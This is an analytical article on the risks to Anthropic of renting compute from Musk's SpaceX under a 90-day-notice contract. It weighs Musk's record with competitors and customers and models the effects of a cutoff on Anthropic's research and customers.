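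The best evidence that Musk will keep his promise is that he made a very similar one to a competitor with few alternatives, and SpaceX did the work.

His further claim, that SpaceX imposes no unfair terms, is harder to check because OneWeb and SpaceX kept their terms confidential. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that SpaceX had asked OneWeb and the Canadian company Kepler to share their rights to radio frequencies before it agreed to launch their satellites, according to Reuters' *SpaceX uses dominance to push rivals to use wireless via Starlink* (2024). OneWeb confirmed a deal over frequencies but said it was unrelated to the launches, according to Gizmodo's *SpaceX Reportedly Strong-Arms Spectrum From Rivals*. Kepler had relied on SpaceX to launch 16 of its 23 satellites, so it would have found such a request hard to refuse. If the Journal was right, SpaceX may use a competitor's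 dependence to get concessions other than a higher price.

Amazon is building a much larger competitor to Starlink, called Leo. GeekWire reported that SpaceX had flown three launches for Leo by the time Amazon disclosed it had reserved ten more. Amazon needs those launches. The Straits Times' *Amazon launches satellites for network to rival Elon Musk’s Starlink* (2026) reports that another supplier's rocket failed on 15 November 2026 and destroyed 40 of Amazon's satellites.

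SpaceX has also tried to hold Amazon back. Amazon could not launch half of its network by the July 2026 deadline and asked the US communications regulator for two more years. SpaceX urged the regulator to refuse, but the regulator granted the extension, according to *FCC Grants Amazon Leo a Lifeline on Satellite Rollout*. None of this contradicts what Musk said in July, because he claimed to offer competitors fair launches, not help with regulators.

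SpaceX's treatment of new customers is more worrying for Anthropic. In 2023 SpaceX's head of commercial sales said that Starlink missions would "move out of the way as needed" for customers, including competitors (The Space Review). But Starlink's share of Falcon 9 missions rose from 54% in 2020 to about 79% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's satellite ambitions squeeze out rivals reliant on its rockets* (2026). Sources told Reuters that at least seven spacecraft companies had heard that the Falcon 9 was full until 2028 or 2029.

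Foust (2026) reported in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* that, by September, executives were saying privately that commercial Falcon 9 launches were effectively no longer for sale. SpaceX plans to move to its larger Starship rocket, and had told investors in its prospectus that it might put its own payloads ahead of other customers'. It doesn't seem to have singled out competitors, and it still flies launches it has already sold. On 13 September it launched three satellites for SES, which, like SpaceX, sells satellite internet.

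Musk's claim about price is better supported. The price of a Falcon 9 launch has risen from about $54 million in 2013 to about $74 million now, roughly in line with inflation. There is no good evidence that competitors pay more than other customers.

If SpaceX treated computing power like rocket launches, it would supply what Anthropic had already contracted for, then decline to renew or expand the rental because it wanted the chips itself. That would be consistent with Musk's July promise and with every launch he cited to support it.

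### Critics on X

Musk is mostly right that his enemies can attack him on X. Politicians, journalists and business rivals do it every day, and most of them keep their accounts.

An important exception came soon after he bought the company. On 6 November 2022, Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech extended to not banning an account that tracked his private jet. Twitter suspended the account on 14 December. The next day it suspended several journalists who had covered the story, including reporters from The New York Times, The Washington Post and CNN. Musk said that sharing his location in real time endangered his family, and that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son. He restored most of the journalists' accounts within days, after users voted for this in a poll.

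Musk broke a public promise more clearly in this case than in any of the others. He knew about the risk when he made the promise, and mentioned it in the same post, but changed his mind after an incident that frightened him. Anthropic might reasonably worry about a similar change of mind, since Musk has said he could take the computers back if its AI harmed humanity.

People who are free to post on X can still face retaliation. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published critical research on hate speech on the platform. X said the group had collected data in breach of its terms. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024 and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech.

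### Cases Musk did not mention

On 18 December 2022, Twitter banned users from promoting their accounts on several competing networks, including Facebook, Instagram and Mastodon. Even a link in a user's profile could break the rule. Musk said Twitter would no longer give competitors free advertising. After an outcry from users, including some of his admirers, Twitter withdrew the policy within about a day and Musk apologised.

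Less than four months later, he did something similar to Substack, which hosts newsletters. On 5 April 2023, Substack announced a feature much like Twitter. Within about two days, Twitter blocked users from liking or sharing many posts that linked to Substack, and warned anyone who clicked such a link that it might be unsafe. Musk said Substack had been trying to download a large part of Twitter's database to start its own version. Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, denied this. Twitter lifted most of the restrictions within days.

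These two cases are good evidence against the idea that hurting competitors is not Musk's style. But the competitors weren't paying Twitter for the links, and Twitter had not promised to carry them. Musk also backed down quickly when users objected. Anthropic could expect some public support if SpaceX cut it off, but SpaceX's business depends much less on pleasing the public than Twitter's did.

#### OpenAI and the Twitter data

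On 4 December 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Musk wrote that he had just learned OpenAI was using Twitter's database to train its models, and that he had put its access "on pause". He said he needed to know more about OpenAI's governance and revenue plans, and complained that it was no longer open-source or a nonprofit. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had been paying about $2 million a year for the data and that Musk thought this was too little.

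Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and already had a grievance. He did not yet have his own AI company, but he founded xAI the following March. The pause appears to have become permanent, and X has since banned outside developers from training large models on its posts.

Musk cut off OpenAI's access to new Twitter posts even though it was paying for them, which is strong evidence that payment alone does not protect an AI developer from him. But OpenAI's payments were tiny compared with Anthropic's rent, which at the full rate is about $37 billion a year, more than 18,000 times as much. Anthropic also needs computers to run Claude, while OpenAI could keep running its models without new Twitter posts.

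#### Starlink in Ukraine

Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered SpaceX to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to its sources, at least a hundred terminals lost service, some troops lost contact with their drones and an operation to surround Russian forces stalled. Three people familiar with the order believed Musk feared that Ukrainian advances would provoke Russia to use nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

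In a separate incident near Crimea that month, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war.

In March 2025 Musk had promised that SpaceX would never turn off Ukraine's terminals, however much he disagreed with its policy. If Reuters was right, he had already cut off service in part of the country. Unlike Anthropic, Ukraine was not a competitor, and governments and donors were paying for only part of its service. But the case matters for Anthropic because it suggests that Musk would interrupt a service people badly needed, without warning, if he thought it might lead to a catastrophe, and he has described advanced AI as a risk of that size.

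#### The threat to retire Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American spacecraft ready to take NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. A few hours later, a user on X advised Musk to cool off, and he wrote, "Good advice. Ok, we won't decommission Dragon."

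SpaceX had contracts with NASA and would have lost a lot of money and goodwill by breaking them. Musk may never have meant to carry out his threat, but he made it in anger, against a customer that was involved only because it was part of Trump's government. Businesses that depend on Claude would have reason to be alarmed by a threat like that even if he withdrew it the same day.

### How the cases compare

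For each case, the table shows whether the other side was paying, whether a contract or regulator limited what Musk could do, and whether he was in a personal dispute. Some of the answers are debatable.

| Case | Paying? | Contract or regulator? | Personal dispute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's patents | No | Tesla's own pledge | No | Tesla kept the pledge on its own terms |
| Superchargers | Yes, through drivers | Agreements with carmakers and conditions on subsidies | No | Tesla opened the network |
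| OneWeb launches | Yes | Contract | No | SpaceX launched the satellites |
| Amazon launches | Yes | Contract | Long rivalry with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos | SpaceX launched satellites but opposed Amazon before the regulator |
| Critics on X | Mostly no | Little | Often | X allows most attacks, with some suspensions and a lawsuit |
| Links to rival networks | No | No | Partly | Twitter banned them for about a day |
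| Substack links | No | No | Possibly | Twitter restricted them for a few days |
| OpenAI's Twitter data | Yes, very little | A licence on unknown terms | Yes | Musk ended the access |
| Starlink in Ukraine | Partly | Unclear | No, but fear of nuclear war | Musk reportedly cut coverage in some areas |
| Dragon | Yes | Contract | Yes | Musk withdrew the threat within hours |
| Anthropic | Yes | Contract, with 90 days' notice from 2027 | Not at present | The rental has grown |

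Contracts mattered more than payment in whether Musk's companies kept supplying a service. Where a contract clearly bound them, they continued, even to Amazon and after the quarrel with Trump. Nearly all the cutoffs happened where he had made no such commitment or where its terms are unknown. This record is reassuring for Anthropic while it has a firm contract, but it is weaker support for a promise that only starts to matter once SpaceX is free to give notice.

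Personal disputes made things worse, though they weren't necessary for a cutoff. Musk was angry with OpenAI and Trump, but he had no known quarrel with Ukraine's soldiers. His relations with Anthropic are fairly good for now, despite his mockery in November. But his relations can change within hours, as they did with Trump, while a data center customer has to plan years ahead.

The OneWeb and OpenAI cases are the most like Anthropic's. OneWeb was a paying competitor that needed scarce capacity from SpaceX, and Musk had promised to treat it well. OpenAI was a paying AI developer that Musk could apparently drop when he liked. OneWeb is the better match now, because Anthropic also pays SpaceX a lot under contract and has no feud with Musk. If Anthropic and Musk fell out after the initial periods end next year, OpenAI would be the better match.

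When SpaceX agreed to help OneWeb, though, Starlink was already far ahead and OneWeb posed little threat. SpaceXAI is behind Anthropic, so Musk has more to gain from slowing Anthropic down than he had from slowing OneWeb. SpaceX has also sold launches to Amazon, which has far more money than OneWeb and so is a harder test of Musk's fairness to a strong competitor. But Amazon has other launch suppliers, and on 3 December Amazon (2026) announced that it had bought 120 more launches from Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, beginning in 2029.

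Google should eventually provide a closer comparison than any of these, since it competes with SpaceXAI and rents the same kind of computers. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* that Musk says Google wants more of them. But Google started paying the full rent only in October, so there is almost no record yet.

These cases are too few to support a precise prediction. Suppose that OneWeb, Amazon, Kepler and SES count as four separate tests, and that SpaceX never refused any of them a launch it had already sold. If the true chance of a refusal were one in three for each customer, all four results would still be good about 20% of the time. The cases are not separate either, because all four involved the same contracts department and the same business reasons. The three worst Twitter cases, which count against Musk, are not separate from one another either,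 since they all happened within about six months of a chaotic takeover.

Musk also picked four cases that flattered him, and journalists are more likely to report a cutoff than a service that continues as normal, so the cases are not a random sample. On this evidence, he will probably honour a contract with Anthropic while it lasts, and a sudden cutoff is unlikely unless he is angry or frightened. His record is a much poorer guide to whether he would renew the contract, because he would then be deciding how to use scarce capacity, and SpaceX has lately been keeping its scarce rockets for itself.

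## The view that Anthropic depends too much on a competitor

On this view, Anthropic could be in trouble even if Musk's promise was sincere, because a competitor can take away a large part of Anthropic's computing power faster than the company could replace it.

Musk's promise on X is not a contract. Anthropic gave nothing in return for it, and a court would struggle to decide what counts as hurting a company "badly". A later chief executive of SpaceX could ignore it. When the companies amended their agreements, they may have had a chance to include the promise, but they kept the 90 days' notice.

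SpaceX also has its own use for the chips, especially those at Colossus II, where it trains Grok. Ninety days is a short time in this industry. Anthropic arranges its compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Even Colossus, which Musk's company built unusually fast, took 122 days.

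All of this is true, but how much it matters depends on how much of Anthropic's computing power SpaceX supplies and what Anthropic could do without it.

### Why Anthropic needed the capacity

In late March 2026, Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to LongYield's *Anthropic's Capacity Crisis* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that paying customers were still running into limits and outages in April. Tech Brew's *the great compute crunch* (2026) said the outages were driving some business customers to competitors.

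Demand exceeded Anthropic's plan by so much that the company could hardly have ordered enough chips in time. To have them ready for the third quarter of 2026, it would have had to arrange them between January and September 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. A year later it was $17.0 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Ordering for twelvefold growth would have been reckless, because a company that overbuilds ends up having spent huge sums on idle data centers, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains.

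The market research firm IDC (2026) noted that Anthropic chose SpaceX over specialist suppliers such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius because SpaceX already had a very large block of Nvidia chips running. IDC took the deal as a sign that the rest of the market could not fully meet the needs of the largest AI developers.

Anthropic eased its usage limits on 6 May, the day it announced the rental. It doubled how much subscribers could use Claude Code, its programming tool, in any five-hour period. It also ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers and raised the API limits for its Opus models. These changes were not due only to SpaceX, which had yet to deliver all of Colossus 1. Anthropic also partly credited its other recent deals.

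Anthropic said the capacity would serve Pro and Max subscribers, so its main use in May was inference. It is less clear how Anthropic uses the chips it has added since. Whether they are used for inference or training may not matter much, because running subscribers' requests at Colossus frees other chips for training.

### How much of Anthropic's compute comes from SpaceX

The user on X reportedly called Anthropic wholly dependent on Musk's computers. That was wrong, but SpaceX's share was large and growing.

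If Bloomberg was right that SpaceX's Customer B is Anthropic, the two companies' accounts imply that SpaceX received roughly 27% of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter (about $1.5 billion of $5.6 billion) and 51% in the third (about $5.0 billion of $9.9 billion). Musk replied to the user at the start of the third quarter, when the share was probably between those figures.

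SpaceX's share of the computing was smaller than its share of the bill, because short-term compute costs more. Anthropic has not said how much more. If SpaceX's compute costs 50% more for the same work, SpaceX supplied about 41% of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter. If it costs twice as much, SpaceX supplied about 34%.

Anthropic has promised other suppliers far more money, spread over many more years. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, averaged over the length of each contract. The figures for Broadcom, which supplies Google-designed AI chips, and for the smaller suppliers Nscale and Lambda come from *AI* (Parekh, 2026), which is based on a draft of Anthropic's registration statement. Anthropic announced the megawatt figures in May.

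| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Average per year | Running or promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | $37.2 billion at the full rate | Over 300 MW at Colossus 1, plus part of Colossus II; full delivery expected in December 2026 |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | Running, with 5,000 MW more, jointly with Broadcom, promised from 2027 |
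| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | Running, with up to 5,000 MW more promised, nearly 1,000 MW of it by the end of 2026 |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | Contract period has just begun |
| Broadcom | More than $160 billion | Five-year leases | Depends on when each lease starts | First systems arriving |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | Varies | Varies | Mostly promised, partly conditional |

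SpaceX is a minor supplier by promised capacity, since Colossus 1's capacity is about 3% of the 10,000 megawatts that Amazon, Google and Broadcom may eventually provide. But it is almost certainly the largest by Anthropic's current spending. At the full rate, its rent is higher than the average minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined, about $34 billion a year. This comparison overstates SpaceX's importance somewhat, because Anthropic can spend more than the minimum with the other three and SpaceX charges more for the same work.

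The user was therefore wrong about the present and even more wrong about the plan for the 2030s. But Anthropic will have to operate through 2027 before much of the promised capacity is running.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic describes a shortage of compute as a threat to its whole business. According to Global Data Center Hub, the company says in its registration statement that it has consistently had more demand than it could serve and has underestimated its needs in the past.

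It also warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing AI products, may "prioritize their own compute needs" and could learn things about Anthropic's business that help them compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). The same reasoning applies to SpaceX, which can get a good idea of how Anthropic's business is doing by seeing whether Anthropic orders more or fewer chips.

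The shortage led Anthropic to spend $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, according to the first amendment, filed on 2 November. Most or all of that probably went to SpaceX. The spending helped push compute costs to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations.

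The amendment also put Anthropic's total commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $213.8 billion, or 24%, was for arrangements that a party could end or that depended on conditions such as the supplier finding money or a site. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment will lapse if Lambda fails to get a lease on its facility. A second amendment on 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

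The $213.8 billion seems to exclude the SpaceX rent that either company could cancel. Anthropic expected to pay only $4.3 billion of that total by the end of September 2027, but its SpaceX rent for July to September 2027 alone would be $9.3 billion. If the total does exclude that rent, it understates how much of Anthropic's future compute is uncertain.

Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the $213.8 billion after September 2027, so most of the capacity it buys would arrive after the first dates on which SpaceX could leave. If Musk is right that lenders have almost stopped financing AI data centers, some of that capacity will arrive late or never. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic would then be more likely to keep the SpaceX rental, despite its high price.

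### If SpaceX gave notice on the first permitted day

If SpaceX gave notice under each agreement as early as it can, starting on 1 January 2027, Anthropic would lose the first part of the capacity on 1 April and the rest on 30 May.

The size of the loss can only be estimated. Figures from Cape Fear Advisors imply that Anthropic will pay its other suppliers about $50 billion in the year to September 2027, or $4.2 billion a month, compared with $3.1 billion a month for SpaceX. If SpaceX charges 50% more than the other suppliers for the same work, it supplies about a third of Anthropic's computing. If the two agreements are equally large, Anthropic would lose a sixth of its computing in April and another sixth at the end of May. If SpaceX charges no premium, the total loss would be about 43%.

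To see what Anthropic could do, take its computing before the cutoff as 100 units, with 33 of them from SpaceX.

The fastest remedy would be to postpone research. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, while serving customers cost $2.4 billion. Research and training evidently took most of the rest. If customers used 40 units by next spring and research used 60, Anthropic could still serve every customer with the remaining 67 units, but only 27 would be left for research, a cut of more than half. Anthropic's next models would be delayed just as SpaceX had more chips available for Grok.

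Anthropic could also tighten usage limits within a day, as it did in March. Cutting customers' use by a quarter would save 10 units. The limits would affect subscribers first, though about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay by use. Many of those businesses can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Customers could start leaving on the day they heard that SpaceX had given Anthropic the required 90 days' notice.

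Higher prices would reduce demand and annoy customers less than outages would. If a 10% increase led customers to use Claude 10% less, Anthropic's revenue would fall by only about 1% and it would save 4 units, a small part of the 33 it had lost. Some large customers have multi-year contracts with discounted rates, which Anthropic presumably could not raise. Other customers could switch to OpenAI, which cut its prices in November to match Anthropic's.

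Moving the work to other chips would be easier for Anthropic than for most companies. It spent years building software that distributes work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips, according to Forlini. The software can choose the best available chip for a task, but Anthropic would still need spare chips. New capacity from Amazon or Google would have to arrive on time, and Anthropic was presumably counting on that capacity for growth.

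Some computing power from other suppliers would arrive during the 90-day notice period. The first racks of one large batch of Google-designed chips, which Broadcom is helping to finance, are already in place. Lenders expect to pay for the batch in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, according to Epoch AI's *Will Financing Bottleneck AI Compute*. At that pace, Anthropic would receive the chips from about four stages during the notice period. Microsoft is less certain to help quickly. It told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late.

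Renting elsewhere would be the hardest part, because other providers might not have enough chips. In April the head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026, Tech Brew reported. If Anthropic ordered new capacity on the day it received notice, at its usual lead times it would get it between January and July 2028, nine to fifteen months after the first SpaceX computers were shut off. Anthropic could afford the replacements, since it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before its share sale. Even if they cost 50% more than SpaceX, the extra $1.55 billion a month would be manageable for a year or two.

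If SpaceX cut Anthropic off, how easily Anthropic could replace the computing power would depend partly on what SpaceX did with the chips. If it rented them to Microsoft, for example, Microsoft would need less from other suppliers, and Anthropic could try to rent what Microsoft no longer wanted. If SpaceX kept them for Grok, there would be fewer chips for everyone else.

Anthropic would probably combine several of these measures, perhaps halving the growth of its research, tightening limits for subscribers and paying high prices for whatever chips it could find. A cutoff on these terms would be very damaging, and Anthropic might lose its lead, but the cutoff is unlikely to "kill" the company in the way the user on X had suggested. A cutoff without notice would be much worse, because Anthropic would lose all 33 units at once and customers would probably face outages while it moved their work.

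These estimates depend most on how fast demand grows. If customers wanted 60 units by spring instead of 40, serving them all would leave only 7 units for research, so Anthropic would almost certainly have to turn some customers away.

### The case for renting from a rival anyway

Without the SpaceX deal in May, Anthropic would have had to keep turning customers away. No supplier without competing AI models had 220,000 idle GPUs to offer. If SpaceX takes its computers back next year, Anthropic will still have used them for about a year when it would otherwise have been short of computing power.

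The third-quarter results suggest the rental was worth its price. Anthropic spent $4.3 billion more on compute than in the second quarter and took in $5.4 billion more revenue. That return was much smaller than on its existing business, where each dollar of compute had brought in about two dollars of revenue, and some of the new revenue might have come without the extra chips. But without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion even after paying for the expensive compute. It also kept customers who might have been hard to win back.

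A sudden cutoff would leave Anthropic worse off than if it had never rented from SpaceX and had grown more slowly. Since the deal, it has taken on customers who expect the capacity SpaceX provides, and it may have ordered less elsewhere because it had Colossus. That risk is a good reason to keep ordering long-term capacity, as Anthropic is doing, but it wasn't a good reason to refuse the chips in May.

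The right to end the SpaceX rental also protects Anthropic. Its customers can stop buying at short notice, but it must pay Google and Amazon the agreed minimums even if it doesn't need the computers. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation, in which case Anthropic could struggle to pay for everything it has ordered. It could then end the rental and save about $37 billion a year. If Anthropic had insisted that SpaceX commit for three years, SpaceX would probably have demanded the same in return.

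Anthropic would find it almost impossible to avoid suppliers that compete with it. Google's Gemini models have been closer to Anthropic's than Grok has for part of this autumn, and Amazon and Microsoft sell their own AI products. A supplier could also harm Anthropic without cutting off its computing power. If Masnick and Gellis are right about the export controls in June, a report by Amazon was enough to take Mythos and Fable off the market.

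Still, SpaceX is a riskier supplier than Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors found that, of the contracts Anthropic describes, SpaceX's is the only one either side can end on 90 days' notice. The other three suppliers have also invested heavily in Anthropic, so they would lose money on their shares if they seriously damaged it. Amazon gained $12.3 billion in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic stock, according to Cape Fear Advisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. SpaceX is not among the investors Forlini lists, and if it holds no shares, it would lose only the rent.

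Anthropic aims to depend less on all its computing suppliers through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips itself and has partners run them in buildings dedicated to its use. The first of these sites opened this year, but the programme will do little to replace SpaceX by next spring because Anthropic secures the buildings first and orders most of the chips later.
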